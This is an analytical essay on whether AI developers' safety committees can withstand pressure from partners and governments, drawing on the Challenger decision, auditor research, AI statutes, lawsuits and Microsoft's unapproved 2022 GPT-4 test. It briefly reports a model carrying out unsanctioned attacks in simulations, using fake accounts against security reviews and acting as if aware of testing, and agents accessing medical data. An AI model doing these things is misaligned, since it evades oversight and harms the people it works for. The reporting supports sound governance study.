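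The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening from testimony. In a conference call that began at about 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled at the advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. He later conceded he might have said the new limit could keep NASA from launching until April.

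Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and Thiokol took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager settled on a recommendation to launch. Kilminster read it to NASA at about 11 p.m., and Hardy asked for it in writing. The shuttle broke up the next day, killing all seven crew members.

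The commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

The case is awkward for anyone who relies on formal authority, because NASA would almost certainly have accepted a refusal from Thiokol. Hardy had said during the call that he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. Earlier that evening Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, had told his superior that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Thiokol knew of the danger in time, and NASA never had to overrule it.

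The officials above Marshall might have welcomed the refusal. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. Thiokol had given way to mid-level managers at its customer. A safety body could likewise give way to an executive who wants the model this month but may not speak for the partner's board.

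### What Thiokol stood to lose

NASA and Thiokol were in the middle of contract talks. GAO's *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, records that Thiokol had been the only supplier since 1973 and that the next order was for 120 to 180 motors. The talks had begun two weeks before the flight and had about two weeks left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. Analysts estimated Thiokol's revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year. In late December, NASA had also announced that it would seek competing bids for the first time, for part of a later order. A NASA official told the newspaper that Thiokol was not pleased and that the announcement had helped lower its price.

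The potential loss was therefore large, but the chance that NASA would inflict it was probably small. Thomas Russell, a spokesman for Thiokol, said that a competitor would need at least five years to start taking business away, and he disputed that the negotiations had influenced the decision. The terms that NASA issued on 21 January, a week before the launch, tend to support him. According to GAO, NASA would not pay for a rival's factory or qualification tests and would reserve at least half of the later order for Thiokol. Potential rivals complained that these terms would inhibit competition.

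Thiokol's own staff thought their managers felt secure, perhaps too secure. In the autumn of 1985 Boisjoly wrote that upper management apparently regarded the programme as "ours for sure and the customer be damned", a remark quoted in *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center. GAO made the related point that a sole supplier may have little incentive to find and correct its own safety problems, and that a customer with no alternative has limited means of making it do so.

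The contract's incentives probably did more damage. Thiokol could earn an incentive fee of up to 14% of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record, according to *Power to Explore*. NASA imposed no financial penalty for damaged seals on earlier flights, so a risky launch cost Thiokol very little unless a shuttle was lost. The seals had leaked more than 25 times by the time of the accident, yet a House committee found that Thiokol had qualified for a near-maximum incentive fee of about $75 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Awarded Thiokol Bonus of $75 Million* (1986).

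These terms had slowed Thiokol's work on the seals long before the conference call, without anyone from NASA having to ask for delay. Only five of the company's 2,500 employees there worked full time on its task force for the seals. To get extra money from NASA for the work, Thiokol would have had to submit a formal change request and so admit that its design had failed.

Thiokol was penalized after the accident, but not severely. In a settlement that avoided lawsuits, it agreed to take no profit on $409 million of work to fix future rockets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Waive Profit on Shuttle Booster Repairs*. GAO later reported that Thiokol redesigned the motors and resumed production as the sole supplier. NASA was still extending its contract two decades later, in a deal that SpaceNews reported would run to May 2007. Because NASA had no other source of motors, it could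 not punish Thiokol very severely for bad advice, and could hardly have done so for a refusal.

If so, fear of losing the contract does not fully explain Thiokol's decision. Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. He recalled that the private discussion had covered tests in which O-rings still sealed after Thiokol had cut large pieces out of them. The witnesses also disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had asked for the reassessment, while Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to reconsider.

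NASA also had some basis for doubting the engineers' case. Gas had blown past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, and neither organisation had statistically analysed seal damage against temperature. *Power to Explore* concludes that the engineers were right to suspect the cold, and that Marshall's managers had good reason to question whether the engineers had demonstrated its effect.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people who live with a known fault gradually come to treat it as acceptable. She rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Marshall's conduct in the months before the accident fits her account. It had formally restricted flights because of seal damage, and Mulloy had then waived the restriction six times in a row. Five days before the accident,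 a Marshall report listed the seal problem as closed.

Lund's explanation is perhaps the most worrying for a safety committee. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motors would fail, and could not. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had no figures. On this account, the customer's objections lowered R, the value that Thiokol's managers put on refusing, whether or not the managers were worried about the contract.

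A rule about the burden of proof might have protected the refusal better than a stronger veto would have. Clause 11 of OpenAI's memorandum gives the SSC some protection of this kind by allowing a member, at least on paper, to act on a worry they cannot quantify.

It also mattered who made the final decision. Boisjoly and Thompson, who were not responsible for the contract, never changed their minds. The managers who reversed the advice were responsible for the business as well as the rocket. Defenders of written powers can fairly cite this as evidence, since they want to give the final decision to people without such a conflict. OpenAI has done this only in part, since most of the SSC's members probably still vote on the company's board and so, like Lund, are responsible for both safety and the business.

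### Auditors and the clients who pay them

Auditing offers many more cases than a single night in 1986 for judging how often dependence defeats written powers, because auditors regularly have to decide whether to displease the companies that pay them. An auditor checks a company's accounts and can withhold approval or attach a warning. In a going-concern report, the auditor warns of substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year. Companies that receive this warning are more likely to change auditors. In 1978 a commission of the American accounting profession called complete independence a practical impossibility, because the client hires and pays the auditor.

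Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter*, tested whether auditors are lenient towards the clients they can least afford to lose. They studied individual offices of the Big Five, the leading accounting firms at the time. No client mattered much to a whole firm, since even the largest accounted for less than 0.2% of all the sales the firm audited. But local offices deal with the clients and sign the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of its office's total. An office that lost a large client might have to cut staff and partners' pay.

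The first test covered 2,439 American companies that reported a loss or a cash outflow from their operations in fiscal year 1996. Auditors gave going-concern reports to 224 of them. If dependence made auditors lenient, clients that were large relative to the audit office should have received these warnings less often than other companies in similar trouble.

Reynolds and Francis found that audit offices were, if anything, more likely to issue warnings about clients that provided more of their business. Their estimate, which allows for bankruptcy risk, recent losses, debt, company size and earlier warnings, implies that the odds of a warning were about 13% higher for a client that provided an extra ten percentage points of an office's business. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is better evidence that auditors weren't lenient with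 large clients than that they were especially strict with them.

The second test measured accruals at 4,952 companies. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet appeared as cash, and they often rest on estimates that a lenient auditor lets managers stretch. Clients that were large relative to the office auditing them had smaller accruals, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. However, all the factors in the test together explained only about 7% of the variation in accruals between companies.

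The likely reason is that larger clients also expose an auditor to larger lawsuits. Reynolds and Francis point out that a claim for a 10% fall in the market value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the annual revenue of any Big Five firm. In the model, P grows with L, and their results suggest that P is usually larger. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li that also found stricter reporting on relatively large clients.

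Reynolds and Francis's result is less conclusive than it looks because of how they measured a client's importance. They estimated fees from the logarithm of each client's sales, and logarithms compress large differences. If an office had two clients, one with sales of $10 million and the other with $10 billion, the larger would count for about 64% of the office on this measure, despite having a thousand times the sales. A client's measured importance therefore depends heavily on how few clients the office has. The finding still held when they left out offices with fewer than three clients.

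A later study fits the dependence argument rather better. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* reports that larger offices issued more going-concern reports and allowed less manipulation of earnings, after controlling for each client's share of the office's business. An office with many clients can more easily withstand losing one. But larger offices may also have more expertise, which would produce the same pattern even if they were no more independent.

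Averages can also hide a disastrous exception. Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had concealed much of its debt. The penalty for giving way to a client was evidently as severe as the theory requires, but the prospect of it did not deter the auditors in that case. A safety body has more reason than most to worry about exceptions, since one wrongly approved model might do more harm than many correct refusals prevent.

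Francis sent the paper to the SEC, the US securities regulator, in September 2000, when it was proposing to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. He wrote that there was no evidence that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors lenient, while acknowledging that his study was not about consulting. (His university chair bore the name of KPMG, another of the Big Five.)

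### Why a safety committee has less protection than an auditor

Outsiders can often tell when an auditor has given in to a client. The audit report is public, and if the company fails soon after a clean report, investors know whom to sue. Both d and P are therefore high. Regulation also makes a refusal hard to ignore, because the SEC does not accept accounts on which the auditor has given an adverse opinion. The client still needs an auditor, though it can look for a more obliging one.

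Reynolds and Francis studied one year in one country, so they could not compare auditors under different rules. Their results fit the threat of lawsuits better than a general duty to be objective, because a lawsuit costs more when the client is larger, while the duty is the same for every client. If that is right, the rules that let investors recover their losses did more to keep auditors firm with large clients than the profession's statements about independence did.

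A committee such as OpenAI's lacks most of this protection, because it works in private and the public cannot enforce its directors' duties. If a model is released too early, the harm may also take months to become visible, or nobody may be able to trace it to the committee's decision. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face may have increased the expected penalty for carelessness at OpenAI, but d for any one approval is probably still closer to the invented 0.1 than to 0.6.

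AI developers also tend to depend more heavily on a few partners than the large accounting firms did. An Australian auditing standard cited by Reynolds and Francis suggests that an office should not regularly take more than 15% of its fees from one client. No single Anthropic customer reaches that level, but resellers account for nearly half of its revenue, and some of them also supply its compute. Diversifying its customers would do little to reduce that dependence. Its cash reserves help more, because they would let it survive a long dispute with a reseller, but they would not help it replace the chips quickly if the same company cut off its supply.

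## The case that the final decision should not be the developer's

If a developer's safety committee has too little protection to refuse a large partner, perhaps someone else should make the final decision. Some customers, especially governments, want this because they object to a developer's power to refuse them. Critics of the industry also want it, but because they object to developers being able to release models that a more cautious judge would have stopped.

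### The customer's argument

An elected government answers to voters, a legislature and the courts, whereas a developer's directors answer mainly to its owners. If the law permits a government to use a model for surveillance but the developer's terms forbid it, the developer has imposed a rule that voters did not approve and cannot repeal. The Pentagon took roughly this position when it wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes.

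Customers also worry about reliability. An army that plans its supply routes with a model needs to know that the model will still work next month, which is hard if the supplier may object halfway through an operation. The developer may also judge badly because it seldom knows the circumstances, which the government may have to keep secret.

The complaint about reliability is strong when a developer changes its terms after the sale, but much weaker when the contract included the restriction from the start, since the customer can buy another model for the forbidden purpose. Mother Jones names eight companies with Defense Department agreements, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. With that many suppliers, one company's refusal is hardly a veto over government policy. It would be closer to a veto if only one model could do the job, or if every developer adopted the same restriction. Governments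 can also make a product unreliable. In summer 2026, Anthropic switched off its top models for customers to comply with a government order.

A lawful use may still be unsafe. Some uses are lawful only because no legislature has considered them, and the law governing a soldier's conduct has little to do with whether his software works. A military might lawfully choose targets with a model that misreads one aerial photograph in fifty. A developer that has measured the error rate has a good reason to withhold the model from that use, and probably knows more about the problem than the buyer does.

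This defence does not cover every use restriction. A developer may believe its model would do the surveillance well and still refuse because it thinks the surveillance is wrong. That is a moral judgment about someone else's policy, and the complaint about accountability is stronger here.

Even so, a supplier is ordinarily free not to sell, whatever its reasons. One exception is the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. But Congress created that exception, and courts can review how a president uses it. Appeals to democracy therefore support a statute that limits a supplier's choice much better than they support a purchasing official who wants the same result through a contract.

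### The public's argument

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but thought it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions, because a company that can cancel a release can also choose to go ahead with it. He wanted a regulatory framework under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

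Jackson's main reason was commercial pressure. Some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. He feared Anthropic might take advantage of a delay at OpenAI, and that companies further behind, such as Google and Meta, had huge incentives to ignore safety concerns. He also doubted OpenAI's candour, since the company had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

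Jackson's most useful evidence concerns a model that OpenAI did release. The day before his article was published, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The institute had no legal power to take the model off the market.

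A legal ban on a release would help a safety committee as well as the public. It would probably lower q, the chance that the partner retaliates in the inequality above, because punishing the developer would not get the partner the model. The partner would have to lobby the government instead. A ban that applied to every developer would also stop the partner from getting an equally dangerous model from a rival, which no committee can do.

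However, control over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. A regulator would also depend on the developer for much of its evidence, and California's attorney general already alleges that OpenAI has obstructed his investigation.

A public authority may also consent for bad reasons, particularly when the government wants the product. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 declared that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An agency under the same president might approve a model quickly because the military was waiting for it. It could also use a safety review as a pretext to delay models from a developer that had refused a different military request.

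Governments can reduce this risk by separating the officials who approve a model from those who buy it, and by letting courts review the approvals. They can also let the developer keep its own right to refuse. Under American drug law, a company cannot sell a new medicine without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but approval does not oblige it to sell. A dangerous model would have to get past both the regulator and the developer's committee under a similar rule for AI. This rule would satisfy Jackson's demand, but not a customer who wants the developer's veto removed.

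### What the statutes can compel

No American statute in the table below requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. The European Union (EU) does not require it either, but it can act against a model once the model is on sale.

| Rule | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Date | Can it require a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on new models and serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 | Only if the developer's own plan does |
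| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 | Only if the developer's own plan does |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
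| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Nobody | None | Signed 29 September 2026 | No |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment. The state cannot reject a plan for being too permissive. It can only penalise a developer that publishes an inadequate document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own plan.

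A fine of $1 million would matter little to a company that raised $122 billion in one funding round. The lawsuit might worry the company more, since it could make internal documents public and alarm investors. Several violations could also multiply the fine. But if a partner threatened to withhold billions, the statutory penalty would do little to strengthen a committee's refusal.

A complaint about OpenAI shows how little power SB 53 gives the state over model releases. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including assessments of loss-of-control risk (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is correct, SB 53 would let the attorney general seek a fine, but it gives him no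 express power to withdraw the models.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving courts a standard to apply to the release itself. The governor and legislators dropped that ban when they brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act still requires faster reports of safety incidents than SB 53 does, generally within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Neither reporting rule requires a developer to tell the state that its safety committee has refused a launch.

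Illinois is the third state in this group. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that its SB 315 had helped move the country towards a common baseline with California and New York. If the resemblance is as close as he suggests, SB 315 also holds developers mainly to plans they write themselves. His account does not establish who would enforce it, what the penalties would be, when it applies or whether anyone could use it to delay a release.

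OpenAI wants Congress to write all three states' laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also calls for a stronger CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. The company has become friendlier to regulation. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, although it had opposed the law. But a developer can sincerely support a law that requires it to publish plans without wanting a regulator that can overrule it.

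The EU's powers come closest to what Jackson wants. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine. For a company with annual turnover of $68 billion, roughly Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion. A developer's directors could credibly tell a partner that they would not risk a fine that large.

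These powers also have limits. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so the EU might not act until customers are already using it. Withdrawing a model in Europe does not stop its sale in the United States, where most of the large partners are based. The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would give a developer little help against a defence ministry that wanted a restriction lifted.

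### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

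The accord could still help. An outside auditor might notice a danger that managers had hidden from a safety committee, and a company without such a committee might create one. But the accord gives neither the auditor nor the committee a legal right to stop a release. A developer that overruled either would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The president also leads the government that buys these companies' models, so his anger is least likely to protect a refusal when the government is the customer being refused.

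### Two OpenAI frameworks, one with statutory penalties

OpenAI has two documents that describe how it handles severe risks: the older and broader Preparedness Framework, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the plan that SB 53 requires, so the attorney general can seek a penalty if OpenAI fails to follow it, but not if OpenAI breaches only the Preparedness Framework.

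The difference between OpenAI's two frameworks matters most before a release. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no such commitment. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

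OpenAI has since designated GPT-6 Astra as having critical cyber capabilities. If the company had kept developing the model without a pause because a large customer was waiting, the coalition could have accused it of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but SB 53 would probably not have penalised that breach.

The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. If OpenAI's own assessment found the risk too high and it released the model anyway, it would violate the framework and could face a fine. SB 53 can give a refusal some legal force only in this case.

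But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable and whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The document calls the threshold decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Both decisions leave managers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, except those for AI improving itself. The company "may" consult outside experts, whereas the Preparedness Framework, as the coalition describes it, provides for outside evaluations and tests of safeguards. A manager under pressure from a partner could approve a doubtful model without obviously breaking the plan.

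OpenAI could also change the plan. Its legal department oversees revisions, and the company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which suggests a weaker power than the approval right in the California memorandum. The committee might still claim that right over a revision that weakened safety. The public would see the change and OpenAI's reasons, but possibly not until 30 days after it took effect.

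The Preparedness Framework still matters legally. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and acknowledged that some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements. A company that promises more than a statute requires can still face legal trouble if the promise misleads people. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The Associated Press reported that California's November lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Such a claim takes longer to prove than a missed deadline, and it is more likely to follow a dangerous release than to prevent one.

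### Florida's request for a court order

Florida has asked a judge to require outside approval before OpenAI develops another model, which the statutes do not provide for. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court for Highlands County, accusing them of releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, including to children. The case went to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

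On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The request would also keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida and stop OpenAI from calling the product safe and reliable.

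Uthmeier relied partly on Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, his brief described the injunction as one that the defendants "have publicly endorsed", and he invited Altman to join the request. This is clever advocacy, but it leaves out that a chief executive can want a slowdown that binds his competitors and still oppose one that binds only his own company.

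OpenAI made that objection itself. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". He also pointed out that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models. But OpenAI could end that pause whenever it felt confident in its safeguards, while the injunction Florida proposed would also have required an outsider to agree.

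The request has weaknesses as a template for public control. The orders WLRN lists do not specify who the third party would be or what standard a model would have to meet. The lawsuit is largely about consumer protection in Florida, and controlling the development of models that nobody in the state has used yet would go well beyond that. A county judge would also have to supervise technical work done mainly in California. The court might answer these practical objections with a narrower order.

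The judge had not ruled on the motion by mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, so no court had yet required OpenAI to obtain outside approval.

Other plaintiffs have asked for comparable orders. On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). On 12 November a group of nonprofits went further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The nonprofits' suit avoids the objection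 that it singles out one company, but it asks a San Francisco court to restrain much of an industry under laws that California did not write for AI.

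## Can the partner release the product without consent? Microsoft and OpenAI

A court or a safety committee can order a developer not to launch a model, but that order does little to stop a partner that already has a copy and the right to use it. Microsoft has been in roughly that position with OpenAI for years. In 2022, it let some people in India use an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, before the two companies' joint safety panel had approved it.

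### Why it matters who has the copy

A trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files. Anyone who has those files, the right software and enough chips can run the model. A developer that keeps the files and sells access over the internet can enforce a refusal by closing the customer's account. Once the customer has the files, the developer can only ask it to stop or take it to court.

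There is no public evidence that Microsoft signed the contract that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right. The SSC can therefore stop OpenAI from launching a model, but it can stop Microsoft from doing so only if Microsoft's licence excludes models the committee has halted.

Storing a model does not in itself give a cloud company permission to use it, but Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including the Bing search engine, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report that draws on Forbes. A few Microsoft teams also had access to the code and the weights, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

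A partner that releases the product without the developer's consent takes some risks. Its customers will blame it if the product goes wrong, and the developer may be slower to share the next model. The second risk is probably the developer's best protection, but it depends on the developer's willingness to quarrel with a company that supplies its money and chips.

### What the joint safety panel had to approve

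The panel was the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft gave the fullest public description of it in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written for the British government. It said that it and OpenAI had set up the DSB's processes in 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the DSB before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Bing.

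For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and included results from adversarial tests and sometimes from outside evaluators. The DSB reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, where it could add safeguards that the model itself lacked.

A joint panel has an advantage over a committee like the SSC because the partner has agreed to the procedure and cannot dismiss it as the developer's internal matter. But the partner also helps decide whether its own plans are refused. Microsoft's description leaves the DSB's power unclear. It covers what triggered a review and what went into one, but not who voted, whether either company could block a release alone, or what would happen to a company that skipped the process.

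### The test in India

At some point in 2022, Microsoft connected an early GPT-4 to Bing for some users in India without the DSB's approval. It is unclear how many people used it or for how long. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot in India since late 2020 using "earlier models", a spokesperson told Semafor in 2023. OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in summer 2022, months before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained about a chatbot that called itself Sydney, which Microsoft later confirmed was a precursor of the new Bing, according to Fortune (2023).

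Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first denied the story and that the company later confirmed it. The statement to Semafor may have been accurate about 2020 while leaving out what happened in 2022.

OpenAI's directors found out by chance, as Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). An employee asked Tasha McCauley, one of the independent directors, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she was leaving a board meeting. Sam Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the required review had been "kind of completely ignored".

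It is less clear what OpenAI's managers knew before the test. thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch it, but the reporting he summarises supports only the weaker claim that Altman did not tell the directors afterwards. According to Madhyamam Online, OpenAI had advised against the test, yet its leadership did not hear of the test at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from lower down in the company. But the outlet may have confused this advice with a very similar warning that OpenAI reportedly gave about Bing's public launch. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own account of the test, which leaves Altman's silence unexplained.

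McCauley testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. She had joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic that the structure could resist pressure from investors, according to Piedmont Exedra. That structure relied on managers to keep the directors informed, and she said the directors had come to doubt that they could trust what Altman told them.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified on the same day. She thought the model Microsoft tested posed no great risk, but she objected to the precedent. A company that wants its safety process to work on a dangerous model needs that process to be reliable beforehand, when skipping it would do little harm.

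A shortcut with a chatbot may be weak evidence of what Microsoft would do with a model that could break into computer networks, because people sensibly take more care when more is at stake. But the DSB's thresholds were supposed to determine which models needed a review, and GPT-4 was one of the models the DSB reviewed. If one business team can decide that a model above the threshold is harmless enough to test on the public, the threshold has no effect. A similar test of a model like GPT-6 Astra could give criminals a useful hacking tool before anyone had added safeguards.

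Microsoft acted before the DSB had decided, so the India test is not quite a case of a partner overriding a refusal. But the effect on a safety body is much the same, and arguably worse, since a body that has refused at least knows what to look out for.

There is also no sign that Microsoft was penalized for the breach. A few months later it invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies went ahead with Bing. In the inequality used earlier, the chance of a penalty (d) and its size (P) were both close to zero. When a lawyer pressed Campbell on OpenAI's need for computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said the mission did not necessarily require it. If she was right, OpenAI could have objected more strongly to the breach without endangering its mission. But its managers were about to launch many commercial products and probably saw it differently.

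### Two other disputes about the DSB

News reports often run the India test together with two disputes about what Altman told his colleagues.

One case concerns features of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. According to Farrow's account, in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the documents and found no approval for the most controversial features. Both accounts say that the DSB had not approved everything Altman said it had, and neither accuses Microsoft of releasing the features on its own.

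The other concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need to go to the DSB. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that OpenAI's lead counsel denied having said so. Dupré (2026) reports that Murati said under oath in May 2026 that she did not believe Altman had been telling the truth about this.

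Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was not there to establish the facts, and Molo's version conflicts with Murati's. Even thezvi, a severe critic of Altman, thought it would not have been crazy to skip DSB review for this model, but he objected to the false statement about the lawyers.

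Only one of the three episodes has public evidence that Microsoft went around the DSB. In the other two, the disputes over the features and GPT-4 Turbo, the alleged obstacle was OpenAI's own chief executive, so changing the contract with Microsoft would not have helped.

### Did OpenAI ask Microsoft to slow down?

In February 2023 Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited number of users. Its chatbot soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him.

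Four months later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly, because it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft launched it anyway. Many outlets carried the story, including Lokmat Times and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, but they were repeating the Journal and are not independent evidence. The report is plausible, since the chatbot gave inaccurate and strange answers, as OpenAI had reportedly predicted. The timing of the story also suited OpenAI, because Bing had already embarrassed Microsoft.

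Even if the report is accurate, a warning is much weaker than a refusal, and the Journal did not report that OpenAI had withheld its consent. Microsoft has said that the DSB reviewed GPT-4, but not when. If the DSB had approved the model by February, Microsoft was entitled to launch. Its executives also had an argument for launching. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that month that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab and that a company has to test it with people (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

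OpenAI was part of the reason Microsoft was in a hurry. It had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft employees worried that it would draw attention away from the new Bing, according to Business Standard. With its own chatbot gaining millions of users, OpenAI was poorly placed to convince Microsoft to wait. Microsoft could reasonably have suspected a commercial motive, whether or not there was one.

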